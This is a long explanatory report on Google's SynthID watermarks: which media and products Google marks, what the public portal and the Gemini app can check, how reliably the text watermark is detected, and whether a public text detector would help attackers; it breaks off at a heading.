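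Text is also vulnerable because of how people use it. Paraphrasing every sentence in a paragraph can remove the mark while keeping most of the paragraph's value to a reader who wants the information. The closest equivalent for a photograph is having another model redraw it, but that may change a face or a street sign, which matters if the picture is supposed to be evidence. Removing the mark is therefore more likely to make some images less useful, though it is still possible.

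Some of the text watermark's fragility comes from Google's method, which takes its seeds from the exact preceding tokens. The Meta researchers mention other watermarks that use the text's meaning to be more robust. In some respects text is the easier medium, since copying doesn't alter it and the watermark need not reduce quality on average. Reliable detection is possible in principle for a long, freely worded essay that nobody has edited.

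### Limits of the medium and decisions by Google

A text checker would often have to return "too short" or "unclear" because of the medium, but the medium does not explain why the public has no checker for Gemini text. Google's *SynthID Detector*, the May 2025 post announcing the portal for its first testers, listed "piece of text" among the things users could upload. Text has not become harder to watermark since then, yet Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the current product page, offers the public portal only for images, video and audio.

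Lower reliability may have influenced the decision, but Google could set a minimum text length or return an inconclusive result, as the Gemini app does for pictures with too little detail. Concern about attackers may also have influenced it. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting queries to make a detector harder to probe, and Rijo reports that the public portal has daily limits and bans automated bulk checks. Google could apply the same restrictions to text.

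Google's disclosures also differ by medium. Outsiders have the code for the text watermark but no way to check Gemini's output. They can check an image file on the portal, but PPC Land notes that Google has not released the trained networks, so nobody outside the company can examine how the detector reaches its result.

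## Which content does Google say it marks, and which can the public check?

Google has said much more about where it places SynthID marks than about who can check for them. SynthID's marking scope is the set of products and kinds of content that Google says it marks. Each checking tool also has a detection scope, which covers the kinds of content it accepts and the people who may use it. The two scopes now match for pictures from the Gemini app, which Google says it marks and anyone with a suitable account can check. They do not match for text from the same app, and it is easy to mistake a statement that Google marks text for an offer to detect the mark.

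### What Google says it marks

SynthID began with images in 2023 and covered audio by the following spring. On 14 May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) extended it to video from Veo, Google's video model, and to text in "the Gemini app and web experience", the consumer versions of Gemini. That description does not include the API, through which other companies use the model.

Two years later, Google's description still referred only to consumer products. *Warning*, Schenk's July 2026 article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, quotes a Google DeepMind page on which the company lists text alongside images, audio and video, and says it embeds the marks across its "generative AI consumer products". A developer who pays for API access could not tell from this whether the text in their own product was marked.

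Google's published totals also don't include a figure for text. The company reported 10 billion marked pieces of content in May 2025. Six months later the total was more than 20 billion, according to *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). Rijo reports that by 19 May 2026 Google was counting over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. The only published number for marked text is still from the trial on Gemini users, in which about half of 20 million responses had the mark.

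In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026), who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, announced on 24 July 2026 that Google would sign the EU's code on marking AI content. The announcement presents SynthID as one of Google's transparency tools and names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. It does not list the kinds of content that Google marks or mention text.

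Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reports that Google made its visible marks on pictures optional in August 2026 but kept SynthID. This makes the invisible mark more important, because a viewer who used to see a small logo in the corner may now need a detector to tell that a picture is AI-generated.

### How text came and went as something to check

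Google's early descriptions of SynthID presented marking and detection together. In June 2024, Google DeepMind wrote on its website that it had expanded SynthID to "watermarking and identifying" text from the Gemini app, and that the system could scan text to help users find out whether Google's tools had produced it. The technology could do this, but Google did not announce a detection portal for outsiders until eleven months later.

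When Google announced SynthID Detector on 20 May 2025, it told users they could upload text, images, audio and video. The portal would highlight the parts of a file most likely to contain a mark. Google explained how this would work for audio (by segment) and images (by area), but not for text. In a footnote, it said the product was still in development and that video and text detection would arrive "in the coming weeks", so at launch the portal could check only images and audio. Google opened it to a first group of testers, with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

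The footnote was easy to miss. In June, AIhub (2025) carried an article by Thomson and colleagues that reported Google's claim that the tool could identify AI-generated text and included the waitlist among its caveats. In November 2025, Google DeepMind still told visitors to its SynthID page to upload an image, video, audio file "or text snippet".

Nobody outside Google seems to know whether early testers ever had text detection. No tester has published an account of checking a text, and there is no public record of Google turning the feature on or withdrawing it. The November 2025 page is the best evidence that it existed, since a company would not normally advertise a missing feature six months after launch. But the evidence is one line of promotional copy, which may be left over from the original plan. The footnote shows that Google intended to release text detection, but no later source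 confirms that it did.

Google built its public checks around media other than text. On 20 November 2025, it began letting Gemini app users upload an image and ask whether Google AI had made it. Kohli and Richardson promised to extend this to "additional formats beyond images, such as video and audio", and to bring it to Google Search. They did not mention text, although the older page with its text snippet was still online that month.

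Video followed in December 2025, according to Rijo. Google offered the image and video checks in every country and language that the Gemini app supports. Audio came next. Google gave no clear date in its announcements, but the title of its help page included audio by March 2026. In May 2026, Search Engine Journal reported that Google had also brought provenance checks to Search and Chrome.

When the portal opened to everyone in October 2026, its description on Google DeepMind's product page no longer listed text among the content it could check. Neither that page nor the posts about the Gemini app explain what happened to the text check that Google had announced in 2025.

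### What the open portal accepts

Google announced the opening on 7 October 2026 in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), a post by the DeepMind vice president who had introduced the portal the year before. Rijo, following the news site TechCrunch, dates the opening to 6 October. The portal accepts 11 image formats, including JPG, PNG and HEIC, three video formats (MP4, MOV and WEBM) and six audio formats, including WAV and MP3. The list does not include PDFs, Word files or pasted text.

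*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that users have to sign in to the portal with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons asked Google about other ways to log in, or checking a file without an account, and a representative repeated that those three were the only options. Most people with a smartphone have one of these accounts, but a newsroom or court may prefer not to upload evidence under an employee's personal login.

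Google deletes an uploaded file after returning the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The daily limits and the ban on automated checks still allow a journalist to check one suspicious video, but they prevent a platform from screening every upload. The same would apply to text if Google added text checks on the same conditions.

The portal improves on the earlier tools mainly by covering several companies. It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and Google says Apple will follow. The Gemini app recognises SynthID marks only in content from Google's own AI, and OpenAI's checking site only in content from OpenAI, so before October someone with a picture of unknown origin had to try both.

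A company's adoption of SynthID does not mean that the public can check its content. In May 2026, Search Engine Journal reported that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, was among the companies adopting SynthID, and Massin listed it as a partner in July. But it is not among the four companies on the portal's front page, and Google does not name it as the next to join. ElevenLabs may not have started marking its audio, or the portal may not yet be able to read the marks. Someone who uploads a suspected ElevenLabs recording and gets no detection cannot tell which of these is true.

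The Gemini app still has its own check, with separate limits. According to Google's help page, a user can check about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files in any 24 hours. Files can be up to 100 MB, videos must be shorter than 90 seconds, and audio must be shorter than an hour.

The help page describes no check for text. If someone pastes a paragraph into Gemini and asks whether Google AI wrote it, Gemini may well answer, but there is no documented watermark test to support the answer. Kohli and Richardson say that even for images, Gemini combines the detector's result with "its own reasoning". For text, the user would get only that reasoning, which amounts to an opinion about style.

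### What Google's tools tell users when they find nothing

Google gives two different accounts of what a negative result means. The Gemini app's help page says that if the app detects no SynthID watermark, Google AI did not create or edit the image or video, though another company's AI may have. According to Rijo, the portal's FAQ says more cautiously that "Watermark not detected" means the portal found no confident signal, which does not entirely rule out AI generation or manipulation.

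The FAQ is right. Google acknowledges on the help page that a mark may no longer be detectable after many alterations, so a picture from Google's AI could lose its mark as it passes through several apps and then test negative. The help page allows for unclear results, but it tells users to read a clear negative as proof that the picture did not come from Google's AI.

The size of the error depends on how often the detector misses a mark. Gowal and colleagues measured a detection rate of about 98% for the partner version of the image mark under severe combinations of alterations. If the detector catches 98% of pictures from Google's AI, and half the pictures someone checks come from Google's AI, a picture with no detected mark would have about a 2% chance of being one of them. The help page would be slightly wrong, but believing it would not harm most users.

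For text, the same sentence would be badly misleading. If half the passages checked came from the marked model, and the detector had the same 80% detection rate and 1% false positive rate as OpenAI's detector, a passage that tested negative would still have a 17% chance of having come from that model. Once rewording had cut the detection rate to 17%, the chance would be about 46%, barely below the 50% chance before the check. Google's text mark may do better or worse, but a public text checker would need the FAQ's wording and probably a stronger warning.

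The FAQ also gives two reasons why the portal may find no watermark in an AI-made file. The file's maker may not have been using SynthID at the time, or heavy modification may have weakened the signal. Google advises uploading the highest-quality copy available and collecting more than one piece of evidence before making a decision. It acknowledges that in very rare cases the portal finds a watermark in content that never had one, but it doesn't publish a false-positive rate.

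### When the Gemini app mixed up its files

Users see the software's report of the detector's result, and in the summer of 2026 Lead Stories found that the Gemini app was reporting it incorrectly. When Lead Stories staff checked a video, Gemini first reported that it had a SynthID mark, then reported in later chats that the same file had none.

Schenk tested Gemini with files of known origin. Gemini generated a picture of a confused robot and animated it into a short video, and Schenk photographed a person and recorded a brief clip. In four separate chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file of the opposite kind and asked again. Every time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file. It labeled a real photo as AI-made when the photo followed an AI picture, and it reported no SynthID watermark in an AI video that followed a real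 one.

Several colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it carried over from an image to a video. Each time, the app displayed a notice that it was contacting a verification tool. Schenk guessed that the detector worked properly but the chatbot confused its results, because Google had built the check into a conversation instead of a separate site. Lead Stories advised readers to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July 2026, a Google representative told Lead Stories that a fix had rolled out worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

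Fact-checkers treat a SynthID detection as very strong evidence, so a fault like this could have led one to call a genuine video fake. Nobody could have found the fault from the published accuracy figures, which cover the detector but not the chatbot people use to reach it. The separate portal has no conversation in which two files could be confused, which is a good reason to prefer it for anything important. Outsiders could find this mistake only because they had access to the tool and to files whose origin they knew, and nobody outside Google can run a similar test on its text detector.

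### The forum thread about API text

*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, the developer forum thread from 2026, contains Google's most specific statements about marking text for other companies. A game developer started the thread after searching Google's documentation. The overview mentioned text marking only for the Gemini app and website, the developer guide presented SynthID-Text as something to add to one's own model, and the information sheet for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model in the game, did not mention watermarks. The developer asked whether the API marked its text, how anyone could detect such a mark, and whether Google planned one if none existed.

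A staff member replied that text from the API had no watermark or other machine-readable provenance signal, and that Google had no current plans to add one. Only other media, such as images and video, were marked. Another user asked whether the same was true of Google AI Studio, the company's website for trying out its models, and Antigravity, its coding tool.

The staff member then checked with the team and posted a correction saying that text from the Gemini API, AI Studio and Antigravity did have a SynthID watermark. A later post dates this to 19 August. The developer asked whether the watermark had always been there or Google had added it recently, since nobody outside Google could check the text. The thread contains no answer.

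Another company asked whether the mark was also present when customers used Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, and whether structured output affected it. Structured output could matter because a fixed format such as JSON leaves the model less choice of tokens. A company that runs a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain pointed out that the staff replies contradicted each other and asked for written confirmation for two named models.

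The last staff reply, which has no visible date, gave them only part of this. It said that Google applies SynthID "across multiple modalities of Google models", that customers don't need to request the mark, and that Google does not publish when marking began for each model. It did not name any model whose text has the mark or address the questions about Vertex AI and structured output.

The reply was much clearer about detection. It confirmed that no public tool, including the portal and the open-source detector, can check text from the hosted API. Google Cloud's AI Content Detection API is in private preview for images, and text support is in development, with no release date.

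### How far to trust a forum reply

The correction is more credible than the first answer because the staff member made it after asking the responsible team, and it reversed their own public statement. The last reply also supports it indirectly, since it would be odd to explain that no tool can verify the marks in API text if that text had none. It is therefore more likely than not that Google was marking at least some API text by August 2026.

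But the thread also shows that a confident reply from staff can be wrong, since the first answer was as definite as the correction. Both answers may have had some basis if Google had only recently begun marking API text and not all staff knew. A developer who relied on the first answer could have started building a marking system they did not need. The correction came with no list of models or start date, and developers cannot test it on their own output.

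Formal documentation would settle most of this. The last staff reply refers developers to a "Google Cloud AI Trust & Transparency Resource Center" for official transparency information and warns that forum replies are informational and not legal advice. A search found no public page of that name. The nearest match is Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*. EU and national authorities, and companies building on Google's models, can use it to send questions about Google's model documentation, but it gives them no statement about text marking that they could put in a compliance file.

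Google's formal statements don't address API text, so they don't contradict the forum correction. That correction is the only public evidence about the API, apart from some indirect support in a later reply. The evidence that Google marks text in the Gemini app is much stronger. Google DeepMind announced it in 2024, and Dathathri and colleagues described the system and the live trial in a scientific journal.

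### The detection tool in development

The promised text support in Google Cloud may not be a watermark detector. In May, InfoQ (2026) described the new API as an addition to SynthID and named Shutterstock, Snap and Canva among the companies trying it. Both InfoQ and Search Engine Journal said it could detect AI content from Google and other popular models. A detector that reads only SynthID marks could not detect content from models that do not use them.

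Google Cloud's technical document *Detect AI-generated images* also describes an API that works like a classifier, and it does not mention SynthID. The API uses machine learning models to analyse "pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns, and spectral anomalies" and combines their findings into an estimate. Google warns customers that the API may wrongly flag real images or miss AI-generated ones, and that they must not take down content or punish users based on its result alone.

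If Google extends the same approach to text, the result will be a classifier that judges style, with the weaknesses that classifiers already have. It could be useful to a platform, but it would not tell the game developer whether a line of dialogue had a watermark. Google could also add a SynthID-Text check to the signals that the API combines. The forum reply suggests this, because staff mentioned the API when asked about verifying watermarks. But customers currently have to apply for access, so text support alone would not let the public check for a watermark.

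### An outside test of the marking claim

Someone without the key can still test whether a model marks its text. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this using only questions that an ordinary customer could send. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, could not see the model's probabilities or change its settings. They developed tests for three families of watermark and ran them at very little cost on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to show that the method was practical.

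The most relevant test looks for a bias that depends on the last few tokens. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence begins with a phrase such as "I bought", followed by one digit repeated several times. The tester varies the verb and the digit separately, and runs each combination many times to estimate how often the model picks a particular fruit.

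An unmarked model may well prefer mangoes, but its preference should not depend much on whether the digit was a 3 or a 7. In a marked model, the digits fill the window of tokens that determines the scores, so changing a digit changes the scores. To use invented numbers, an unmarked model might choose "mangoes" about 40% of the time after either digit, while a marked one might choose it 90% of the time after sevens and 5% after threes. The verb comes before the window, so the pattern should be the same for "I bought" and "I sold".

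The tester arranges the results in a grid, with verbs along one side and digits along the other, and flags the cells where the fruit is unusually common or rare. If there is a watermark, the flags should line up by digit. To rule out coincidence, the tester then shuffles the grid many times and counts how often an equally strong pattern appears by chance. If one rarely appears, the model probably has a watermark.

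SynthID-Text should be open to this kind of test, because its g-values depend on the previous four tokens. Its guarantee of non-distortion doesn't prevent detection, because the guarantee applies to the average over all seeds, and the tester holds the seed fixed by repeating the same four tokens. However, SynthID-Text skips any context it has already used. If each digit is one token, four sevens before the fruit work well, but with five, the same four-token context occurs twice and the software leaves the fruit unmarked. If the software also stored contexts from one answer to the next, only the first of many identical questions would get a marked answer. Gloaguen and colleagues developed a separate test for watermarks that do this, which checks whether the model's choices differ between new and stored contexts.

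In 2024, the ETH Zurich group tested its method on SynthID-Text. The group detected the watermark in a Gemma model but found no sign of it in the API for Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's hosted models at the time. This is the only published outside test of whether Google watermarks text from its hosted models.

The Gemma result makes the Gemini result more informative because it shows that the approach can find this kind of mark. The simplest explanation is that Google was not marking text from that API in 2024, which fits that year's announcement of text marking for the app and website only. However, a test can miss a mark if the settings differ from those the tester expects, for instance if the software keeps a longer record of past contexts. The Gemini result also does not refute the August 2026 correction, because the companies in the forum thread use newer models and Google may have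 started marking API text since then. Repeating the test on those models would provide much better evidence than another forum reply.

A test like this can only show whether a model watermarks its text. It works because the tester can ask the same question hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. Someone with a suspicious email sees each word once, in one context, and any of those words could also have come from an unmarked model or a person. To check the email, they would need to know which words the key favoured after each group of four tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ such groups, far too many to test by querying the model. The detector calculates the scores directly from the key, so a single passage can be enough for Google but not for anyone else.

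### Marking and public checks by medium

The dates in the last column are those of the statement or report.

| Medium | Marked, according to Google | Public check | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes, since 2023 | Gemini app since November 2025; portal since October 2026 | Kohli and Richardson, November 2025; Kohli, October 2026 |
| Video | Yes, from Veo since May 2024 | Gemini app since December 2025; portal since October 2026 | Google DeepMind, May 2024; Rijo, October 2026 |
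| Audio | Yes, by May 2024 | Gemini app by March 2026; portal since October 2026 | Google DeepMind, May 2024; Google, March 2026; Rijo, October 2026 |
| Text from the Gemini app and website | Yes, since May 2024 | None | Google DeepMind, May 2024; Google DeepMind, November 2026 |
| Text from the Gemini API, AI Studio and Antigravity | Yes, according to a forum reply; start date not published | None | *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, August 2026 and later undated reply |
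| Text from Gemini on Vertex AI | Asked in the forum, with no specific answer | None | *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, undated reply |

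## How reliably can the text mark be detected by someone who has the key?

Anyone who holds the watermarking key can score a passage almost instantly, but how reliable the score is depends on the passage. In 2024 Google DeepMind said the watermark is harder to detect in short or factual answers and in text that has been thoroughly rewritten or translated, but it gave no detection rates. The only figure in its announcement comes from an illustration in which a detector gives a drafted email a 99.9% probability of being watermarked.

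Researchers have since measured detection on open models, using their own keys. Their results are the best available evidence about Gemini, though only indirect.

### Detection rates for unedited text

In 2024, Dathathri and colleagues published detection curves for SynthID-Text and two older methods, tested on several models. Gumbel sampling, like the non-distortionary form of SynthID-Text, preserves the model's probabilities on average. Soft Red List raises the probability of a part of the vocabulary selected with the key. Non-distortionary SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling, and the distortionary form was easier to detect than Soft Red List.

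*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, a 2025 study from the University of Pennsylvania, gives the clearest later figures. Three open models (OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B) continued 1,000 web documents, and the researchers set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested SynthID-Text in six languages, using a different small model for each. The table also includes Chen and colleagues' results for 30 tournament rounds, because they used a much stricter false positive rate.

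| Study | Models | Text | False positive rate | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness-of-fit study | Average of three, 1.3 to 13 billion parameters | 200 tokens, temperature 0.3 | 1% | 41.2% |
| Same | Same | 400 tokens, temperature 0.3 | 1% | 55.6% |
| Same | Same | 200 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 1% | 97.2% |
| Same | Same | 400 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 1% | 97.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 250 tokens | 0.01% | 88.4% |
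| Chen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 250 tokens | 0.01% | 83.2% |
| Park and colleagues | Six, 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | Up to 256 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 5% | 99.2% |

The goodness-of-fit rows show results for the better of two existing detection scores. In English, 200 tokens is about 800 characters, or one long paragraph. At that length, a key holder can detect the mark in most freely worded text from a small model.

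Two studies from Meta measure how strong the evidence for a watermark is by the chance that unmarked text would score as high as marked text. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Llama-3.2-3B reworded 100 passages from Dickens, each about 200 tokens long. Gumbel sampling gave the best combination of text quality and detectability, followed by SynthID-Text and MorphMark. *TextSeal* compares Meta's new watermark with SynthID-Text on 400-token answers from Qwen 3.5-27B, a larger open model. TextSeal's mark was easier to detect than SynthID-Text's at every level of variety between answers.

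*TextSeal* also gives figures for SynthID-Text on long chains of mathematical reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model. For the median chain, unmarked text would have less than one chance in a trillion of scoring as high. But these chains averaged more than 3,000 tokens. If the evidence is spread evenly through them, a typical 400-token excerpt would just reach the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so a detector would catch about half of such excerpts.

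The studies disagree on whether SynthID-Text is easier to detect than Gumbel sampling. The goodness-of-fit study found Gumbel sampling easier to detect at every temperature and length in its main comparison. At temperature 0.3 and 200 tokens, the detector missed 18.5% of Gumbel sampling's texts and 58.8% of SynthID-Text's. Park and colleagues found the reverse, with SynthID-Text at 99.2% and Gumbel sampling at 97.9%. Neither of these teams had a stake in either method, unlike Google, which was testing its own, and Meta, which was promoting a rival. The ranking probably depends on the models, settings and detectors. With Gumbel sampling, the same prompt and key also always produce the same answer, a drawback that detection rates don't measure.

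### Length, temperature and the choice of model

Temperature affected the detection rate more than length did in these results. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 more than doubled the rate at 200 tokens, because the models had more plausible words to choose from. Doubling the length at temperature 0.3 added only 14 percentage points.

That is less than simple statistics would predict. If every passage had the same amount of signal per token, doubling the length should have raised detection from 41% to about 74%. The likely explanation is that some passages have plenty of signal at 200 tokens, while others have so little that another 200 hardly help. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular text will be detected. A recipe or a legal definition may be missed at a length where an essay would be easy to detect.

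The shortest passages in the table are 200 tokens, but many chatbot answers are shorter. By rough extrapolation from the 97.2% result, the same detector would catch about 75% of 100-token passages and 42% of 50-token ones. These estimates assume that shorter passages allow as much choice of wording as the tested ones, but short answers often allow less.

The choice of model may matter most for Gemini. In the rephrasing study, which compared models from four families, larger models preserved a text's meaning better but left weaker marks. Google's open Gemma 3 models hardly ever produced a strong mark, even at the smallest size, because their next tokens were so predictable. Rewording leaves a model less freedom than writing from scratch, so this does not show that Gemini's essays are hard to mark. But *TextSeal* warns that modern reasoning models have lost much of their entropy through reinforcement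 learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The models in the table have at most 13 billion parameters, and the same detector would probably achieve lower detection rates on text from a leading commercial model.

### Language

Park and colleagues used 500 Wikipedia prompts and 500 news prompts in each language. They set the threshold separately for each combination of language and subject, so that the detector would wrongly flag 5% of the human texts in that group. The detector caught this share of SynthID-Text passages:

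| Language | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 99.8% |
| Chinese | 99.6% | 100% |
| Korean | 98.6% | 100% |
| Japanese | 100% | 100% |
| German | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Arabic | 99.4% | 100% |

SynthID-Text works outside English. German news had the lowest detection rate, but most of the other eight watermarks in the comparison also did worst there, so the cause is probably the German model or the news prompts.

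However, a 5% false positive rate is lenient, and detection looks good in nearly every language at that rate. *TextSeal* tested its own mark at a 0.1% false positive rate, using one model for all languages, and caught 83% of texts in Arabic, 54% in English and 51% in Japanese. Those figures are for a different watermark, but they show that a strict threshold can reveal gaps between languages that don't appear at a lenient one. SynthID-Text may have similar gaps, so a public detector would need testing in each language at the threshold it used.

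### Edited and mixed text

The goodness-of-fit study also tested SynthID-Text after random edits, at temperature 1.0 and again with a 1% false positive rate.

| Change | Length | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of words deleted | 250 tokens | 97.1% |
| 20% of words deleted | 250 tokens | 94.0% |
| 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 300 tokens | 97.7% |
| 20% of words replaced by synonyms | 300 tokens | 94.5% |

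These losses are far smaller than the drop Rijo reported for OpenAI's text mark after somewhat heavier editing. The strength of the signal before editing may explain part of the difference. Each changed token disturbs up to five positions, so changing 20% of tokens at random leaves only about a third of positions intact. A text that started far above the threshold can lose two thirds of its signal and still be detected. But if a detector detects 90% of a group of texts before editing, the same loss would cut that to about 13%.

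Text from the Pennsylvania models probably started well above the detection threshold because the models ran at a high temperature. Text from a model with more predictable word choices would start closer to the threshold, so the small losses in the table may not apply to Gemini.

Google says that thorough rewriting and translation make the mark harder to detect, but doesn't say by how much. A translation shares almost no four-token sequences with the original, so its score should be close to that of unmarked text, unless Gemini did the translating.

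Mixing marked text with human writing also weakens detection. *TextSeal* describes a test that placed 400 marked tokens inside longer Wikipedia texts. Detectors that scored the whole document could no longer find the mark at a 1% false positive rate once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. SynthID-Text's mean score is also taken over the whole document, so it has the same weakness. A single Gemini paragraph pasted into a long dissertation would probably go undetected.

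A detector can instead search the document section by section. In the same test, this search still found TextSeal's mark in 12,000-token documents, but it failed when the researchers split the 400 tokens into five pieces and scattered them through an 8,000-token document.

Searching a document passage by passage also raises the risk of a false positive. If a teacher checks 20 paragraphs of an unmarked essay separately, each with a 1% false positive rate, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be flagged. Keeping the risk for the whole essay near 1% requires a false positive rate of about 0.05% per paragraph, and at that setting the detector will miss more marked paragraphs.

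### How to choose a threshold

The operator of a detector first decides how often it may wrongly flag an unmarked text. With the simple mean score, the operator can then calculate the threshold from the coin-flip model, because the usual size of a chance deviation from 0.5 depends only on the number of g-values:

threshold = 0.5 + z × 0.5 / √(rounds × tokens)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that matches the chosen false positive rate. It is 2.33 for 1% and 3.72 for 0.01%. With 30 rounds, the thresholds are:

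| Usable tokens | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.521 | 0.534 |
| 200 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 800 | 0.508 | 0.512 |

Short texts need a higher score to be flagged as watermarked because their average scores vary more by chance. A single threshold for all lengths would wrongly flag too many short texts or miss too many long ones.

The calculation is accurate only if the coin-flip model is. Repeated phrases violate the model's assumptions, so the detector skips them. The key can violate them too, because a random key may happen to favour some common word sequences, which slightly shifts the average for ordinary writing. The rephrasing study gives a shift from 0.5 to 0.505 as an example.

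For a mark with one value per token, a shift of that size would raise a nominal 1% false positive rate to about 1.4% at 200 tokens, 9% at 10,000 and 80% at 100,000. A detector that rarely flags human-written emails could therefore flag most human-written books. The Meta researchers tried 50 keys on unmarked text for each setup, chose the one whose results came closest to the theory, and then checked the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. Google could screen its keys in the same way, but outsiders would have to trust that it had, or test the detector on a large amount of old human writing.

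### Detectors that learn from examples

The Bayesian detector has no such formula, and a result of 99% does not mean that only 1% of unmarked texts would score as high. *TextSeal* reports that the detector's performance dropped sharply on kinds of text unlike its training data.

The Meta team also says that Google's trained detector is not open source and that it could not reproduce comparable results from Google's description. Google's research code does include a version of the detector. Because Meta's comparison used a simpler score, it may understate how well Google can detect the mark with its trained detector.

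A trained detector can still have a known false positive rate if its operator measures it. The operator runs the detector on many unmarked texts and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share scores above it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, the operator needs about 30,000 unmarked texts with no false flags. The measured rate applies only to similar writing. Park and colleagues say that their own thresholds, too, would have to be reset for other human writing.

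Other detectors may find the same mark more often. The goodness-of-fit study mainly tested scores that use the distribution of all the values in a text as well as their average. For 400-token SynthID-Text passages at temperature 0.3, the best of these raised detection from 55.6% to 89.6%. Much of the gain came from repetition, which is common at low temperatures and distorts the distribution. When the researchers removed repeated values from 200-token passages, the new scores did about as well as the old ones. The new scores' false positive rate on ordinary web pages stayed close to 1%, but repetitive human writing, such as song lyrics or contracts, could cause more false positives.

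A detector can also give more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice. *TextSeal* estimates how much choice the model had by running a language model over the text. For its own mark, weighting with a small model made the median score about 25 times less likely to arise by chance, and weighting with the model that wrote the text made it about 2,500 times less likely. The rephrasing study found only modest gains from a cruder version that ignored tokens where the model had little choice. Google could try weighting with Gemini, but it would have to run a large model for every check.

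### What the error rates mean for 10,000 essays

As an illustration, suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 500 of which are watermarked Gemini text. If the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it correctly flags 450 essays, misses 50, and wrongly flags 95 of the other 9,500. About one in six of the 545 flagged essays therefore has no watermark.

With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detector would wrongly flag about one essay. But a stricter threshold normally catches fewer marked essays too. For the same essays and the same score, the true positive rate would fall from 90% to roughly 46%. The detector would then flag about 230 marked essays correctly and miss 270. Getting back to 90% would take essays nearly twice as long, and only about one flag in 450 would then be wrong. A stronger mark would also help, and the results of Chen and colleagues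 show that a true positive rate above 80% is possible at this threshold with small models and only 250 tokens.

At the 5% false positive rate that Park and colleagues used, the detector would wrongly flag 475 of the 9,500 unmarked essays. Even if it caught all 500 marked ones, nearly half of its flags would be wrong, so this setting is unsuitable for accusing students, though it is useful for comparing watermarks.

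The university usually wants to know whether a student used AI at all, but the Gemini detector is designed to identify only Gemini's text. Suppose 1,500 of the other 9,500 essays came from ChatGPT, Claude and other companies' models. With a 1% false positive rate, the detector would flag about 15 of them by chance and miss the rest. Even if it caught every Gemini essay, it would miss most of the AI-written ones.

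## Should the text detector be open to everyone?

The university in the last example could not run its check on Gemini text because Google does not offer a text checker to outsiders. A search found no public explanation from Google, and the last staff reply in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking* gives no reason either.

Some of the public may not know that the portal doesn't check text. The summary of Kohli's October announcement describes a platform for checking "online content", without excluding text. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com wrongly reported in *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026) that the portal checks text too.

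The arguments for restriction below therefore come from researchers and journalists, and they may not be Google's own reasons.

### How much a detector helps an attacker

Researchers usually defend secret detectors on security grounds. Someone who can query a detector learns a little about the watermark from each answer, and could use this to remove the watermark from AI text or imitate it on text the model never wrote. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), from Meta and the University of Maryland, measured the security advantage of keeping a detector secret. They point out that researchers had previously taken this advantage for granted without measuring it.

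The team watermarked an open model's answers to 1,000 questions and tried to remove the marks. It also tried to forge marks on human-written answers. The detector's false positive rate was 0.1%. The table shows the range of results for four watermarks, all versions of Gumbel sampling or Soft Red List.

| What the attacker can see | Marks removed by rewording | Marks forged on human text |
|---|---|---|
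| No detector | 70% to 95% | At most 0.4% |
| A yes or no for each text | 81% to 99% | At most 1.1% |
| A score for every token | Over 99% | Up to 79% |

Attackers could remove most watermarks by rewording the text, even without a detector. Access to a detector that gave only yes-or-no answers raised the removal rate by 4 to 11 percentage points and let them make slightly fewer changes to the text, but forgery still succeeded only about as often as by chance. Access to scores for each token made forgery practical, and Milis and colleagues conclude that no company should release a fully transparent detector. A single exact probability for the whole text reveals nearly as much as token scores, so a public service should return a verdict without a number.

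These results weaken the security argument considerably, but the team tested only the attacks it thought of, and a cleverer attacker might learn more from yes-or-no answers. The team also has a stake in the outcome, because its proposed solution builds on Meta's own watermark, TextSeal.

Google already accepts a similar risk for images. Each attempt to exploit a yes-or-no detector takes at least one query, so the portal's sign-in, daily limits and ban on automated checks would also hinder anyone processing texts in bulk. They would do less against someone with a single text, but the text mark is so easy to remove that this person can probably do it already by rewording the text without a detector. A public detector would therefore add less risk than it might seem.

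### False accusations

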